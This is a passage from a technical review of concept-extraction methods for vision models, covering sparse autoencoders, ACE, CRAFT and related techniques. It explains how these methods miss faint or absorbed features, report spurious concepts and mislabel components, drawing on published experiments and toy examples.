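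The first paper also simplified the network's activations, as an extraction method does, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance in order. With only the top two directions kept, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but it did no better than chance on the hard feature until at least four were kept. Adding more easy features to the task moved the hard one further down the order. Yet when Lampinen and colleagues moved the activations along the hard feature's faint direction, they could flip the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the easy one.

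Hard features explain less variance than easy ones partly because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. Rarity has a similar effect. Features that were on in 10% of the training data explained less variance than equally difficult features that were on in half of it, although the network had learned both.

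Results for images are less consistent. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report the colour, shape and texture of objects in synthetic pictures. In plain convolutional networks, colour, the easiest feature, took up the most variance at the last pooling layer. In ResNets, shape took up the most, although both kinds of network learned it the slowest. When the task was to say whether two objects matched, the match took up less variance than basic properties of an object in both kinds of network, but this difference had nearly disappeared by the layer before the output. A vision model may well represent some of the features it uses with little variance, but a feature's simplicity does not reliably predict whether it will be one of them. Lampinen and colleagues add that SAEs could inherit this bias because of their loss function, but they did not measure this.

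Some evidence also suggests that the dropped features matter less. In the ResNet50 study, Fel and colleagues scored each of the 10,000 features for complexity, based on how late in the network a linear probe could first read it, and found that the more complex features tended to have less influence on the classifier's decisions. But those features came from a dictionary fitted to reconstruct the activations, so the ranking could not include anything the dictionary had already dropped.

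A linear probe can distinguish a faint feature from an absent one because it works even at small amplitudes. In the toy case, a probe that reads a₂ is always correct. Training one probe on the original activations and another on the reconstruction is more informative. If only the first probe detects the feature, the extraction lost it. If neither does, the model probably doesn't encode the feature linearly.

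### Concepts split between latents or absorbed by one

An SAE can also store a concept in full without giving it a latent of its own. In feature splitting, the dictionary has latents for, say, dogs' faces, running dogs and dogs on sofas, but none for dogs in general. Suppose these three latents respond only to dogs and cover 40%, 30% and 30% of the dog photographs. The best one has an F1 of 0.57 for "dog", so the concept counts as missed at a cut-off of 0.7, even though the three together cover every dog photograph.

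Feature absorption is harder to spot. For example, a "dog" latent responds to most dogs but is inactive on dalmatians, because a "dalmatian" latent represents the general dog concept there instead. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs on language models, explains that the incentive for absorption exists wherever one concept implies another. Every dalmatian is a dog, so the activations for a dalmatian contain the general dog pattern g plus a specific pattern d. Suppose both patterns have length 1 and are at right angles. One dictionary stores g and d in separate latents, while another stores g in the "dog" latent and g + d, scaled to length 1, in the "dalmatian" latent.

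| For a photograph of a dalmatian | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Sparsity penalty | 2λ | about 1.41λ |
| "Dog" latent | Active | Inactive |

If a breed latent absorbs the "dog" feature, the SAE can reconstruct a photograph of that breed equally well without activating its "dog" latent. Using one fewer latent also lowers the sparsity penalty. A top-k SAE has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its k active latents to represent something else in the picture. The top-activating images of the "dog" latent show only dogs and give no sign that a breed is missing. One missing breed would do little harm to recall, but ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds as separate classes, so a model trained on it has a reason to encode each of them, and the gaps could add up.

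Chanin and colleagues first demonstrated absorption in language models, using latents for the first letter of a word. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later version of their test. A probe learns to recognise words that begin with S, and the latent that best matches the probe counts as the main S latent. The test then collects the words that the probe recognises but the main latent misses. If another latent is active on such a word and points in nearly the same direction as the probe, it has absorbed the feature. *SAEBench* notes that the main latent often still responds weakly while other latents make up the difference, and that the boundaries between them are unpredictable.

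Absorption may be an overlap between concepts that the SAE has formed itself, rather than a specific concept taking over cases of a more general one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* repeated the test on the language model Gemma 2 and found that the absorbing latents were almost never sub-concepts of the letter. About half of the words they responded to did not begin with it. In one SAE, the main S latent missed 682 words that begin with S, and 306 of those were absorbed by a latent for the fragment "st", which also responded to strings such as "estanding".

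Comparable measurements for vision models are hard to find, so the dalmatian example is a prediction from the sparsity argument, not a finding. There is better evidence that a visual concept can need several latents. The same paper trained SAEs on the output of DINOv3, an image encoder, for ten ImageNet classes. The best single latent for "tench" had an F1 of only 0.446. Counting an image as a tench only if the five best latents were all active raised this to 0.768. Requiring all five can only remove images, so the improvement came from removing the false positives of a latent that was too broad, not from reuniting a concept that had been split in the sense above. The result also depends on the type of SAE. Across ten image classes and five kinds of text review, a single latent from a top-k SAE gave the best overall score for 12 of the 15.

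The letter test would carry over to images with little change. A researcher would train a probe for "dog" and run it on the dog photographs where the "dog" latent is inactive, such as those of dalmatians. If the probe still detects a dog, and another active latent points in a similar direction to the probe, that latent has absorbed the concept. If the probe also fails, the model may not group dalmatians with other dogs at that layer, in which case the SAE did not cause the miss.

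### Latents that miss the cutoff

In a top-k SAE, a latent can have a positive score for an image and still end up at zero because k others scored higher. Its top-activating images don't reveal this, since they are by definition the images on which it did well. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured what those examples leave out. A latent's sensitivity is the probability that it is active on an input that resembles its activating examples:

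sensitivity = similar inputs on which the latent is active / all similar inputs

Their experiments concern language models. For each latent, they collected 15 texts that activate it, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten more like them, and measured sensitivity as the fraction of the new texts that activated it. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those were at 0.2 or below. To check whether the new texts resembled the originals, human raters compared them without knowing which was which. The raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for the real examples themselves.

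About 6% of the clear-looking latents were unreliable. The true share may be higher, because Tian and colleagues left out latents too rare to supply 15 examples. The SAE they tested used a learned threshold for each latent instead of a fixed k, so a limit on the number of active latents can't explain its failures. They also found that wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, directly studied the limit on how many latents can be active, again in language models. They trained top-k SAEs on GPT-2 with three widths and three values of k, paraphrased texts, and checked whether latents active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. Common latents mostly stayed active. The table gives the results for rare latents (active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs), averaged over the widths.

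| Limit on active latents (k) | Sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Reconstruction improved over the same range, with the error in the widest SAEs falling from 1.35 to 0.89. Width made hardly any difference when k was fixed, whereas Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity declined with width across seven SAE variants.

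Raising the limit k probably makes weak latents less reliable because scores bunch together further down the ranking. At k = 32, the last latent included usually scores somewhat higher than the first one excluded. At k = 128, the two are often nearly tied, and a small change of wording swaps them. In the SAEs that Huang and colleagues examined most closely, latents nearest the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases and those furthest above it in 0.6%. A latent can also keep its place in the ranking but drop out because its score falls to zero or below. The table does not follow the same rare latents through the three settings, because the latents differ from one SAE to the next.

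Lowering k makes absorption worse, so it is not an obvious solution. In the Gemma 2 experiments, the chance that a general latent was active alongside a specific one rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99 as the SAEs allowed more active latents. In the top-k SAEs, the general latent usually had a positive score but was excluded because other latents ranked higher, so the cutoff causes some of what looks like absorption.

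Huang and colleagues kept k fixed and added a training term that keeps a latent ranked above its closest competitors when the wording changes. This raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points on new texts, with little change in reconstruction. For images, a second photograph of the same bird or a slightly shifted crop could replace the reworded text.

Another proposal lets the number of active latents vary from image to image. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* subtracts a threshold τ from every score, sets negative results to zero, and picks τ so that the rest sum to 1. With scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, τ is about 0.57 and all three latents stay active. With scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.3, τ is 1 and only the top one does. In the paper's illustration, a complex image gets six concepts and a simple one gets two. This helps when an image has more or fewer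 concepts than a fixed k, but it does not help with a faint feature next to a strong one. If the scores are 3 and 1, as in the toy example, τ is 2 and the second feature is again set to zero.

The cutoff is among the easiest causes to confirm because the SAE computes each latent's score before discarding it. If a latent scores higher on striped wings than on plain ones but stays just below the cutoff, the model encoded the stripes and the SAE detected them. If the feature were not in the activations, no latent's score could separate the two groups.

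### Components that the method found and discarded

Pruning rules discard some concepts that pass all the earlier steps. In ACE, for example, suppose a feature appears in 12 of the 50 images for a class. That is 24%, so its cluster fails both of the rules that depend on the share of images. The cluster can still pass if it has more than 100 segments, but that would take an average of more than eight from each of the 12 images, so ACE is unlikely to report the feature. Grobrügge and colleagues object that ACE discards segments and clusters without accounting for how much information is lost. Their own method ignores regions that cover less than 1% of the image, which could rule out a bird's eye-ring.

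Ranking can also cause concepts to be missed. ConceptScope orders latents by their mean activation over a class. A latent that activates at 5 on 2% of the images and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.1, so it ranks below one that activates at 0.2 on every image. The rarer latent might represent a watermark or a hospital tag that determines the model's prediction whenever it appears, but a list of only the top three or four concepts per class can omit it.

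A researcher can diagnose this without a probe if someone kept the full set of components and the method's ranking of them. If the researcher finds "striped wings" among the discarded components, the method found the concept but left it out of the report.

### Proposed repairs

Nested dictionaries are meant to reduce absorption. In the Matryoshka SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, the first few latents have to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. If the smallest group contains "dog" but not "dalmatian", leaving "dog" inactive on a dalmatian has no benefit there and adds error, so the incentive in the table above is much weaker. The method was designed with language models in mind. It assumes that concepts nest, but most absorbing latents were found not to be sub-concepts of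 anything, which suggests that it can only be a partial fix. It also doesn't help with faint features, because the smallest group will fill up with whatever has the most variance.

Multi-dimensional concepts can span several directions in activation space instead of one. In the version that Grobrügge and colleagues built on, the algorithm groups activation vectors that lie close to a common plane or higher-dimensional subspace, and each subspace becomes a concept. This can keep together variations of a concept that would otherwise be split into separate components. The method also keeps a leftover subspace for everything that no concept covers, which is more useful for finding missed concepts. The contributions of the concepts and the leftover add up exactly to the class score, so the leftover's contribution shows how much of the score the concepts do not explain.

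In the toy example, the output weights are 1/3 and 1. A list that contains only the first feature accounts for a tenth of the squared length of those weights, so nine tenths is left over. The same omission looked like only 10% when measured by variance. The nine tenths overstates the omission, since the second feature is responsible for half of the output. The leftover also has no name or picture, so it doesn't identify what is missing.

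People also struggled to tell apart the concepts produced by the original version. Grobrügge and colleagues asked 41 people to match a highlighted part of an image to one of five concepts, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. People were right 31% of the time with the original version, 43% with ACE and 70% with the new method, which takes its image regions from a segmentation model trained on outlines that people had marked. This is a large improvement, but it comes from returning to segments, which cannot capture number, position or absence. When Grobrügge and colleagues tested how well the concepts explained the classifier's decisions, they also excluded regions that belonged to the leftover, assuming these carried little meaning.

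Human-guided search is less automated. Zhao and colleagues' tool, ConceptExtract, arranges image patches by similarity and can mark those where the model makes mistakes. As a small network learns the user's concept, the user corrects its confident mistakes. In a case study of a model for road scenes, this process produced the concepts "shadow" and "cloud". Clustering tends to group lighting effects such as shadow with road or grass. The developers looked for shadow because it can make a model miss objects on the road. The tool still starts from patches, and it can only find concepts that a user notices or suspects, whereas ACE found basketball jerseys without anyone having to suspect them.

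## Spurious concepts

An extraction method can also report a concept that the model never learned or does not use. The usual evidence for a concept is that a component's top-activating images look alike, but a set of images that all show striped fabric does not establish that the model has a concept of striped fabric. The method might have returned a group of similar images whatever the activations were. The resemblance might come from the photographs rather than from anything the model learned, or from chance if the dictionary is large. Another run might have produced different groups. A model can also encode striped fabric without letting it affect the output, which matters if the list of concepts is supposed to explain the model's decisions.

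### Components extracted from noise

ACE's clustering step returns 25 clusters because that number is set in advance. If random numbers replaced the segments' activations, k-means would still divide the segments into 25 groups. The segments nearest each centre would still have more similar values than segments picked at random, because k-means groups segments by that similarity.

ACE's pruning rules remove rare clusters, so they would not remove clusters made from noise, which are not rare. Dividing 7,250 segments into 25 clusters gives an average of 290 per cluster. If those 290 came at random from the 50 images, they would nearly always cover at least 49 of them, and the rule requires only more than half. Non-negative factorisation likewise returns as many components as the user requests. An SAE is a partial exception, since some of its latents may never activate.

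Showing only the strongest responses adds some resemblance of its own. Suppose that activations vary independently and equally in D directions around their average, and that a component is just a random direction among them. Out of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the top five would lie about 4.5 standard deviations from the average along that direction. For two of these images, measured from the average,

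cosine similarity ≈ 4.5² / (4.5² + D − 1)

The similarity between the activations of two ordinary images would be about 0. For the top-activating images of a random component, it is 0.02 when the activations vary in D = 1,000 dimensions and 0.69 when D = 10. So if most of the variation in the activations lies in a few directions, even a random component has top-activating images with similar activations. Whether these images also look alike to a person depends on what those directions represent. A similarity in overall colour, for example, would certainly be visible.

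### Groups from untrained networks

Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet50 with random weights, a test taken from earlier work on heatmaps. They showed the three most important concepts for the class "chain saw". The trained network's concepts were groups of crops that looked like an engine, a blade or a head. The random network's were "mainly based on color histograms", so the crops in a group had a similar mix of colours. Fel and colleagues count this as a pass because randomising the weights changed the concepts drastically.

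The check supports the claim that CRAFT's results depend on the weights. It also weakens the argument from similar pictures, because a network that had learned nothing still produced groups with a visible theme, and CRAFT ranked them by importance for chain saws. The check covers only one class and three concepts, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that "orange" on a list of concepts needs more support than "engine".

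In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran larger experiments of this kind on language models. They trained top-k SAEs on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For some copies, they drew the weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A second language model then described 100 latents per SAE from the texts that activated them. To test a description, they marked words in new examples and asked the language model which examples had the right words marked.

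For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word of the input with fresh noise every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. Latents could therefore score well without a trained model, but only if the input had consistent structure.

The structure may survive random layers quite easily. Suppose an input x is a mixture of a few features from a large set, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives

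Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The amounts in z are the same and only the directions have changed, so an SAE could recover z from Wx even though W has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, and another is that random networks make their activations sparser than the input. Heap and colleagues' toy experiments gave some support to both.

The scores did not capture a difference between the latents. In the random models, they tended to respond to a single word or a few words at every layer, while in the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words. CRAFT's colour groups may be the visual counterpart of the single-word latents, since colour also takes very little processing to detect.

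Training makes a difference in some settings. For the smallest Pythia models, random weights gave noticeably lower scores than trained ones. Heap and colleagues also cite work on board games in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They do not rule out that SAEs find something real in trained models, but they argue that a good average score does not prove it.

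In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version they froze the decoder, which holds the latents' directions, at random values. In another they did the same to the encoder, which determines what each latent responds to. A "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions move, but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or more.

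The soft-frozen SAE almost matched an ordinary one on automated interpretability, scoring 0.88 against 0.90, and several other common scores did not clearly separate the two either. However, the soft-frozen SAE is not a very random baseline, because a direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned part of length 0.6, and the encoder was free to learn anything. With the decoder fully frozen, the SAE reconstructed 0.58 of the variance, against 0.85 for an ordinary SAE.

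The frozen encoder is closer to chance, because each latent responds to a random projection of the activations and training can adjust only its threshold. About 30% of these latents still scored above 0.7 on interpretability, where guessing would score 0.5. Only about 1% were dead, so almost all of the dictionary was in use.

### Chance matches in large dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the size of the dictionary explains part of this. Their SAEs had 73,728 or 131,072 latents, and with so many, some will correlate with a given concept by chance. If each of N independent latents matches the concept with probability p, then

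P(at least one match) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The table uses p = 0.1%, an invented figure.

| Number of latents | Example | Expected matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | CRAFT's components for one class | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 128 | | 0.13 | 12% |
| 3,103 | Latents that ConceptScope kept | 3.1 | 96% |
| 4,096 | | 4.1 | 98% |
| 32,768 | ConceptScope's full dictionary | 33 | Almost 100% |

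A researcher who searches 4,096 latents for "striped wings" and finds one that fits has learned very little if one random latent in a thousand would fit as well. To reduce the chance of a lucky match to 5%, the researcher would need a criterion so strict that only one random latent in 80,000 met it. The same problem arises when a researcher starts with a unit and searches for a concept that fits it. If each of the 1,197 classes in Broden had a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching a random unit, the probability of at least one match would be 70%.

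Real latents are not independent, which lowers these figures. If the 4,096 latents came in groups of 32 that always responded together, there would be only 128 separate chances, and the probability would drop back to 12%. The value of p is also not known in advance, and depends on how strict the match has to be and how common the concept is.

Testing the chosen latent on new images, as Choi and Lim did for ConceptScope, helps detect a latent that matched the concept only by chance on the photographs used in the search, because it will do worse on others. But a random direction can also point partly towards a real concept, and it will then predict that concept on new images too. To control for this, a researcher can search a random dictionary of the same size, on the same activations, for its best match. Only the margin by which the SAE's latent beats that match counts as evidence that the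 SAE learned the concept.

### Results that change with the random seed

K-means, factorisation and SAE training usually all start from random values, and different starting values can lead to different components. Sometimes the data simply do not determine the answer. Take three crops with two activations each, (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). One exact factorisation uses the components (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another uses (2, 1) and (1, 2):

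(1, 1) = ⅓ × (2, 1) + ⅓ × (1, 2)

The other two crops are the components themselves. Both factorisations reconstruct every crop perfectly without negative numbers, so the objective does not favour either. If the first activation tracks fur and the second tracks grass, one run produces the concepts "fur" and "grass", while the other produces "mostly fur with some grass" and "mostly grass with some fur".

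Fel and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT's solutions may not be unique, but say that low variance between runs reassured them. In the repeated runs they describe, they measured how fast the class score changed as they removed or added concepts in order of importance. Two different sets of components could give similar score curves, so low variance in this measure does not establish that the runs found the same components.

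For SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues list sensitivity to the starting values among the known problems. *Archetypal SAE* takes up the problem for large vision models. It measures stability by training twice and comparing the two dictionaries. Since the order of the latents is arbitrary, the comparison first pairs each direction dᵢ in one dictionary with a direction d′ᵢ in the other, choosing the pairing that gives the highest total similarity:

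stability = average of cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ) over all pairs

A score of 1 means both runs found the same directions. Unrelated dictionaries score somewhat above 0, because the pairing picks the best matches available. With 8,192 random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions, the closest match to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.12.

*Archetypal SAE* remedies this by tying the dictionary to the data: each direction has to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1. A relaxed version allows small departures from this rule, which improves reconstruction. In the three-crop example, the rule excludes the components (1, 0) and (0, 1), because no weighted average of the crops can contain a zero. The only exact solution left is (2, 1) and (1, 2), so every run has to find it.

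A stable answer can still be wrong, as it would be in that example if the model separates fur from grass but every crop contains some of both. A random network might also give quite stable colour groups. So although a component that disappears with a new seed is a poor candidate for a learned concept, reappearing with every seed is only weak evidence for one.

### Components that the output does not depend on

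Even if a component passes all of these checks and the activations do encode striped fabric, the output may not depend on it. The earlier toy example had activations 3s₁ and s₂ and an output of s₁ + s₂. If we add a third activation, 4s₃, that the output does not use, its variance is 16 out of a total of 26, so a method limited to one component will return s₃. The top-activating images for s₃ could look perfectly alike, and it would accurately describe the activations, but it would have no effect on the decision.

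*Archetypal SAE* includes a partial check on this. It finds the dictionary entry closest to each class's direction in a classifier's last layer and averages the similarities. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object that this considers only the best match and does not translate into errors in the output. (A best match also tends to improve as the dictionary grows, for the reason in the table above.) They also object to deletion tests, including the kind CRAFT uses, because setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and can produce activations unlike any that occur in practice, for which the model's output means little.

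Their own measure asks whether the output can be computed from the explanation. A simple formula, which they call a surrogate, takes the amount of each concept in an image, multiplies it by the concept's reported importance and adds up the results:

estimated score for class c = Σ importance(c, k) × amount(c, k)

The sum runs over the concepts k that the method reports for class c. The formula has no adjustable parameters and uses only what the method shows to its users. Kumar and Ahuja choose it because it resembles what a reader has to do mentally to get from a list of concepts to a prediction. They apply it to the last layer, where the classifier itself works in this way. If h is the activation vector and f(c) holds the weights for class c, then apart from a constant

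score(c) = h · f(c) = ‖f(c)‖ × (h · f(c) / ‖f(c)‖)

So a single direction per class, with an importance equal to the length of f(c), reproduces the output exactly. To get their main error measure, they convert the scores into class probabilities p and compare these with the surrogate's probabilities p̂:

error = ½ Σ |p(c) − p̂(c)|

The error is 0 if the probabilities agree and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

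Kumar and Ahuja first tested the measure on explanations whose quality they knew, for a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the 101 object classes of the Caltech-101 dataset. The perfect explanation had an error of 0. The error rose to 0.862 with random importances and to 0.883 when the directions were random too.

Two older measures failed the same test. One rebuilds the activations from the concepts and runs the original last layer on them. It never uses the concepts' importances, so it gave a perfect result even when they were random. The other trains a small neural network to do the rebuilding. In one version, its predictions agreed with the model's on 9% of images for the perfect explanation and on 97.6% for the fully random one. A surrogate that can learn may make up for a poor explanation by learning to match the model's predictions itself.

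They then compared seven extraction methods with five concepts per class. ICE is an earlier factorisation method, ConceptSHAP trains directions to preserve the model's accuracy, and CDISCO uses singular value decomposition. MCD is the original method for multi-dimensional concepts, and HU-MCD is the version by Grobrügge and colleagues.

| Explanation | Error in class probabilities | Same top class as the model |
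|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| Random directions and importances | 0.883 | 1.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful to the model. CRAFT's explanations usually gave the right class, but their probabilities were about as far off as those of a random explanation. The SAE did best on this classifier and on two others for the same task, although its error on one of them, VGG11, was 0.567. As the number of concepts grew, CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure, whereas MCD and HU-MCD improved and then levelled off.

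The comparison is somewhat unfair to CRAFT, which extracts a separate set of concepts for each class from that class's images. To estimate all 101 scores for one photograph, the surrogate has to use 100 sets of concepts from other classes' images, and Kumar and Ahuja give this as a main reason for the errors. The importances also suit the formula poorly. They are total Sobol indices, which Fel and colleagues designed to rank concepts, but the formula uses them as multipliers. A total Sobol index is a share of variance and is never negative, so a concept that counts against a class still gets a positive weight.

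A high error therefore means that adding up the listed concepts according to their stated importance does not reproduce the output. It does not show that any particular concept is spurious. To test that, a researcher still has to change the concept and see whether the output changes, and concepts are difficult to erase cleanly. The surrogate also works only at the last layer, because in earlier layers the output is no longer a simple sum of the activations.

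### Training for agreement with the output

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, in *FACE*, try to fix the problem during extraction. Their method starts from the same non-negative factorisation as CRAFT. If A′ is the reconstruction of the activations A, and h is the part of the network that turns activations into predictions, then for small errors

h(A) − h(A′) ≈ J × (A − A′)

J is the table of derivatives of h, which gives the rate at which each prediction changes with each activation. Where J is large, a small reconstruction error can change the prediction a lot. In the toy example, an error of 1 in the second activation changes the output by 1, while the same error in the third has no effect.

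Bhusal and colleagues therefore add a second term to the quantity that the factorisation minimises. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, between the model's predictions before and after reconstruction. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality,

½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)| ≤ √(KL / 2)

where p and q are the two sets of class probabilities. A divergence of 0.02, for example, limits the left side to 0.1. Bhusal and colleagues say that minimising reconstruction error alone gives no such guarantee. Strictly, it does give one if there is a limit on how fast the output can change with the activations, but that guarantee may be too loose to be useful.

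The left side is the same error measure that Kumar and Ahuja use, but a good result in one test does not imply a good one in the other. FACE rebuilds the activations and passes them through the original network, so its guarantee does not involve the importance scores that readers see. Bhusal and colleagues report better faithfulness and sparsity than existing methods for ResNet and MobileNet on three image datasets. They measured faithfulness by adding and removing concepts, which Kumar and Ahuja consider unreliable. Bhusal and colleagues also note that FACE suits only convolutional networks and that they did not test it with people.

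FACE is probably more effective against missed concepts than against spurious ones. Its extra term penalises a factorisation that leaves out something the output needs, but doesn't penalise a component that the output ignores, and such a component still reduces the reconstruction error. In the toy example, FACE might drop the third activation if it could extract only one component, but would keep it if it could extract three.

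Kumar and Ahuja accept that simplifying an explanation always makes it somewhat less faithful, and nobody expects five concepts per class to reproduce every probability of a deep network. However, their perfect explanation used only one direction per class, so the loss comes from requiring directions that people can recognise rather than from keeping the list short. Some loss may be acceptable for that purpose. How much depends on what the explanation is for, but it should at least do clearly better than random directions with random importances. The need to simplify also justifies only leaving concepts out, not including spurious ones, because removing a concept that doesn't affect the output would shorten the list without making it any less faithful to the model's decisions.

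## Real components given the wrong name

A component can respond reliably to something in the images, and the classifier can depend on it, while its label describes something else. For example, a latent might respond to water but be labelled "boat". The latent is neither missed nor spurious, but a reader who trusts the label will wrongly expect it to stay inactive on an image of an empty harbour. Such errors can come from the images used to name the component or from the vocabulary available to the naming method. In concept bottleneck models, where the names are chosen first, they can also come from the annotations.

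### How a label can fail to fit

A label is too broad if it also describes many images that don't activate the component, as "water" would for a latent that responds only to waves. It is too narrow if it describes only some of the images that do activate it. A label can also name something that often appears with the feature, such as boats with waves. Some components respond to several unrelated things, and the label names only one, as "pool table" would for a neuron that responds to both pool tables and horses. No broader everyday word covers both.

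Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, score a label by comparing the images it describes with the images that activate the component:

label precision = images in both groups / images that the label describes

label recall = images in both groups / images that activate the component

These are the component's earlier scores with precision and recall swapped. In the bird example, the component had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.60, so the label "striped wings" has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.80. A label that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow, or that gives only one of several meanings, has low recall. If most pictures of water contain boats, the label "boat" on a water latent may score almost as well on both measures as the label "water".

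Meissen and colleagues also tested their naming method on directions whose correct names they knew. They trained linear probes for 14 attributes of computer-generated faces and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 name each probe's direction from example images. Several names were right, such as "closed eyes" and "wearing sunglasses", but about a third were inaccurate.

| True attribute | Name from GPT-4.1 | What is wrong |
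|---|---|---|
| Dark hair | Visible natural hair (no head coverings) | Too broad |
| Mouth open | Wide open mouth (shouting/screaming expression) | Too narrow |
| Headphones | Wearing a headset with microphone | Too narrow, unless every headset in the collection has a microphone |
| Blonde hair | Light blonde hair and pale pigmentation | Adds a feature that tends to occur with it |
| Red lipstick | Dark/Black Lipstick | Wrong colour |

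These faults hardly affected the average score. The generated names had an F1 of 85.2%, and the true names had 88.2%. (Even the true names fall short of 100% because the probes make mistakes.)

### Why the strongest images mislead

Top-activating images tend to show extreme cases, which makes labels based on them too narrow. If a latent responds to open mouths, its top-activating images may all show people screaming. These images can also leave out a second concept that a neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to both horses and pool tables, but slightly more to pool tables, its top five images could all be pool tables.

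Co-occurring features get into labels because a handful of images cannot rule them out. Suppose that 90% of the photographs with water also contain a boat. The chance that all n examples contain one is

0.9ⁿ

which is 59% for five examples and 8% for 24. This assumes that someone picks the examples at random. The strongest ones usually resemble each other more than that, so the real chance is probably higher. ConceptScope named each latent from its five strongest images.

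Labels can be too broad when the namer is given only images that activate the component, because it may then choose a feature that every image in the collection has. Including images that don't activate the component helps to exclude such features.

Meissen and colleagues measured how much these choices matter on three collections: SynthFace, the computer-generated faces; Hancock, tissue slides from head and neck cancers; and BigEarthNet, satellite images of ten European countries. They trained an SAE on an image encoder for each collection. They used DINOv3 for the faces and satellite images, and UNI2, an encoder built for tissue, for the slides. The SAEs had 512 latents, except the one for tissue, which had 768. GPT-4.1 named the latents, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, also named those for the faces.

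To score a name, they gave GPT-4.1 the name, up to 100 new images that activated the latent and up to 100 that did not, and asked which images showed the concept. Guessing would give an F1 of about 50%. The published F1 figures seem to average the score for "present" with the score for "absent", since some are lower than both the precision and the recall printed beside them. GPT-4.1 judged every name, including its own.

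The table gives the average F1, in percent, for names from GPT-4.1. The first three rows vary the number of examples, and the last three vary which part of the latent's activation range the examples come from.

| Examples shown | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.2 | 64.3 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 57.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| 24 | 60.9 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| Random, from the upper half of the range | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
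| Random, from the top tenth | 64.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| The very strongest | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |

More examples helped in every case, but the first four gave most of the gain. Using only the strongest examples scored about six points lower than the best setting on tissue and satellite images, and less than one point lower on faces.

Meissen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The first is that the strongest examples in real collections are often outliers. For example, a latent for reduced staining, where the tissue has taken up less dye than usual, may respond most strongly to empty slides, which have no tissue to stain. A namer shown those slides would reasonably answer "blank image". (Meissen and colleagues give this as an illustration and report no measurements for it.) The second is that the strongest examples are less varied, which makes it harder to tell the concept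 from everything else they share. A program renders the SynthFace images to a fixed recipe and produces few outliers, so the strongest examples there are clear examples of the concept.

The best layout for the example images also varied by image type. Arranging them in two grids gave better names for faces than showing them separately (59.9% compared with 56.1%), but showing them separately was better for tissue and satellite images by a little under two percentage points.

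Highlighting can also mislead the model that names the latents. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) marked the image regions that activated each latent before showing the images to GPT-4.1. For a skin-lesion classifier, some of the names referred to skin tone. De Santis and colleagues think the highlighting slightly changed how the skin around the moles looked, and that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted this change.

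### Edited images as contrast

The ideal contrast for a picture with the concept would be the same picture without it. Meissen and colleagues tried to generate such pairs. Let z be the encoding of an image, v the latent's direction, a the latent's current strength along v and a* the strength they want. They compute

z* = z + v (a* − a) / ‖v‖²

which changes the strength to exactly a* and moves the encoding in no other direction. An image generator trained to turn encodings back into pictures then draws one picture with a high strength and one with a low strength. If it works, a man with glasses becomes the same man without them.

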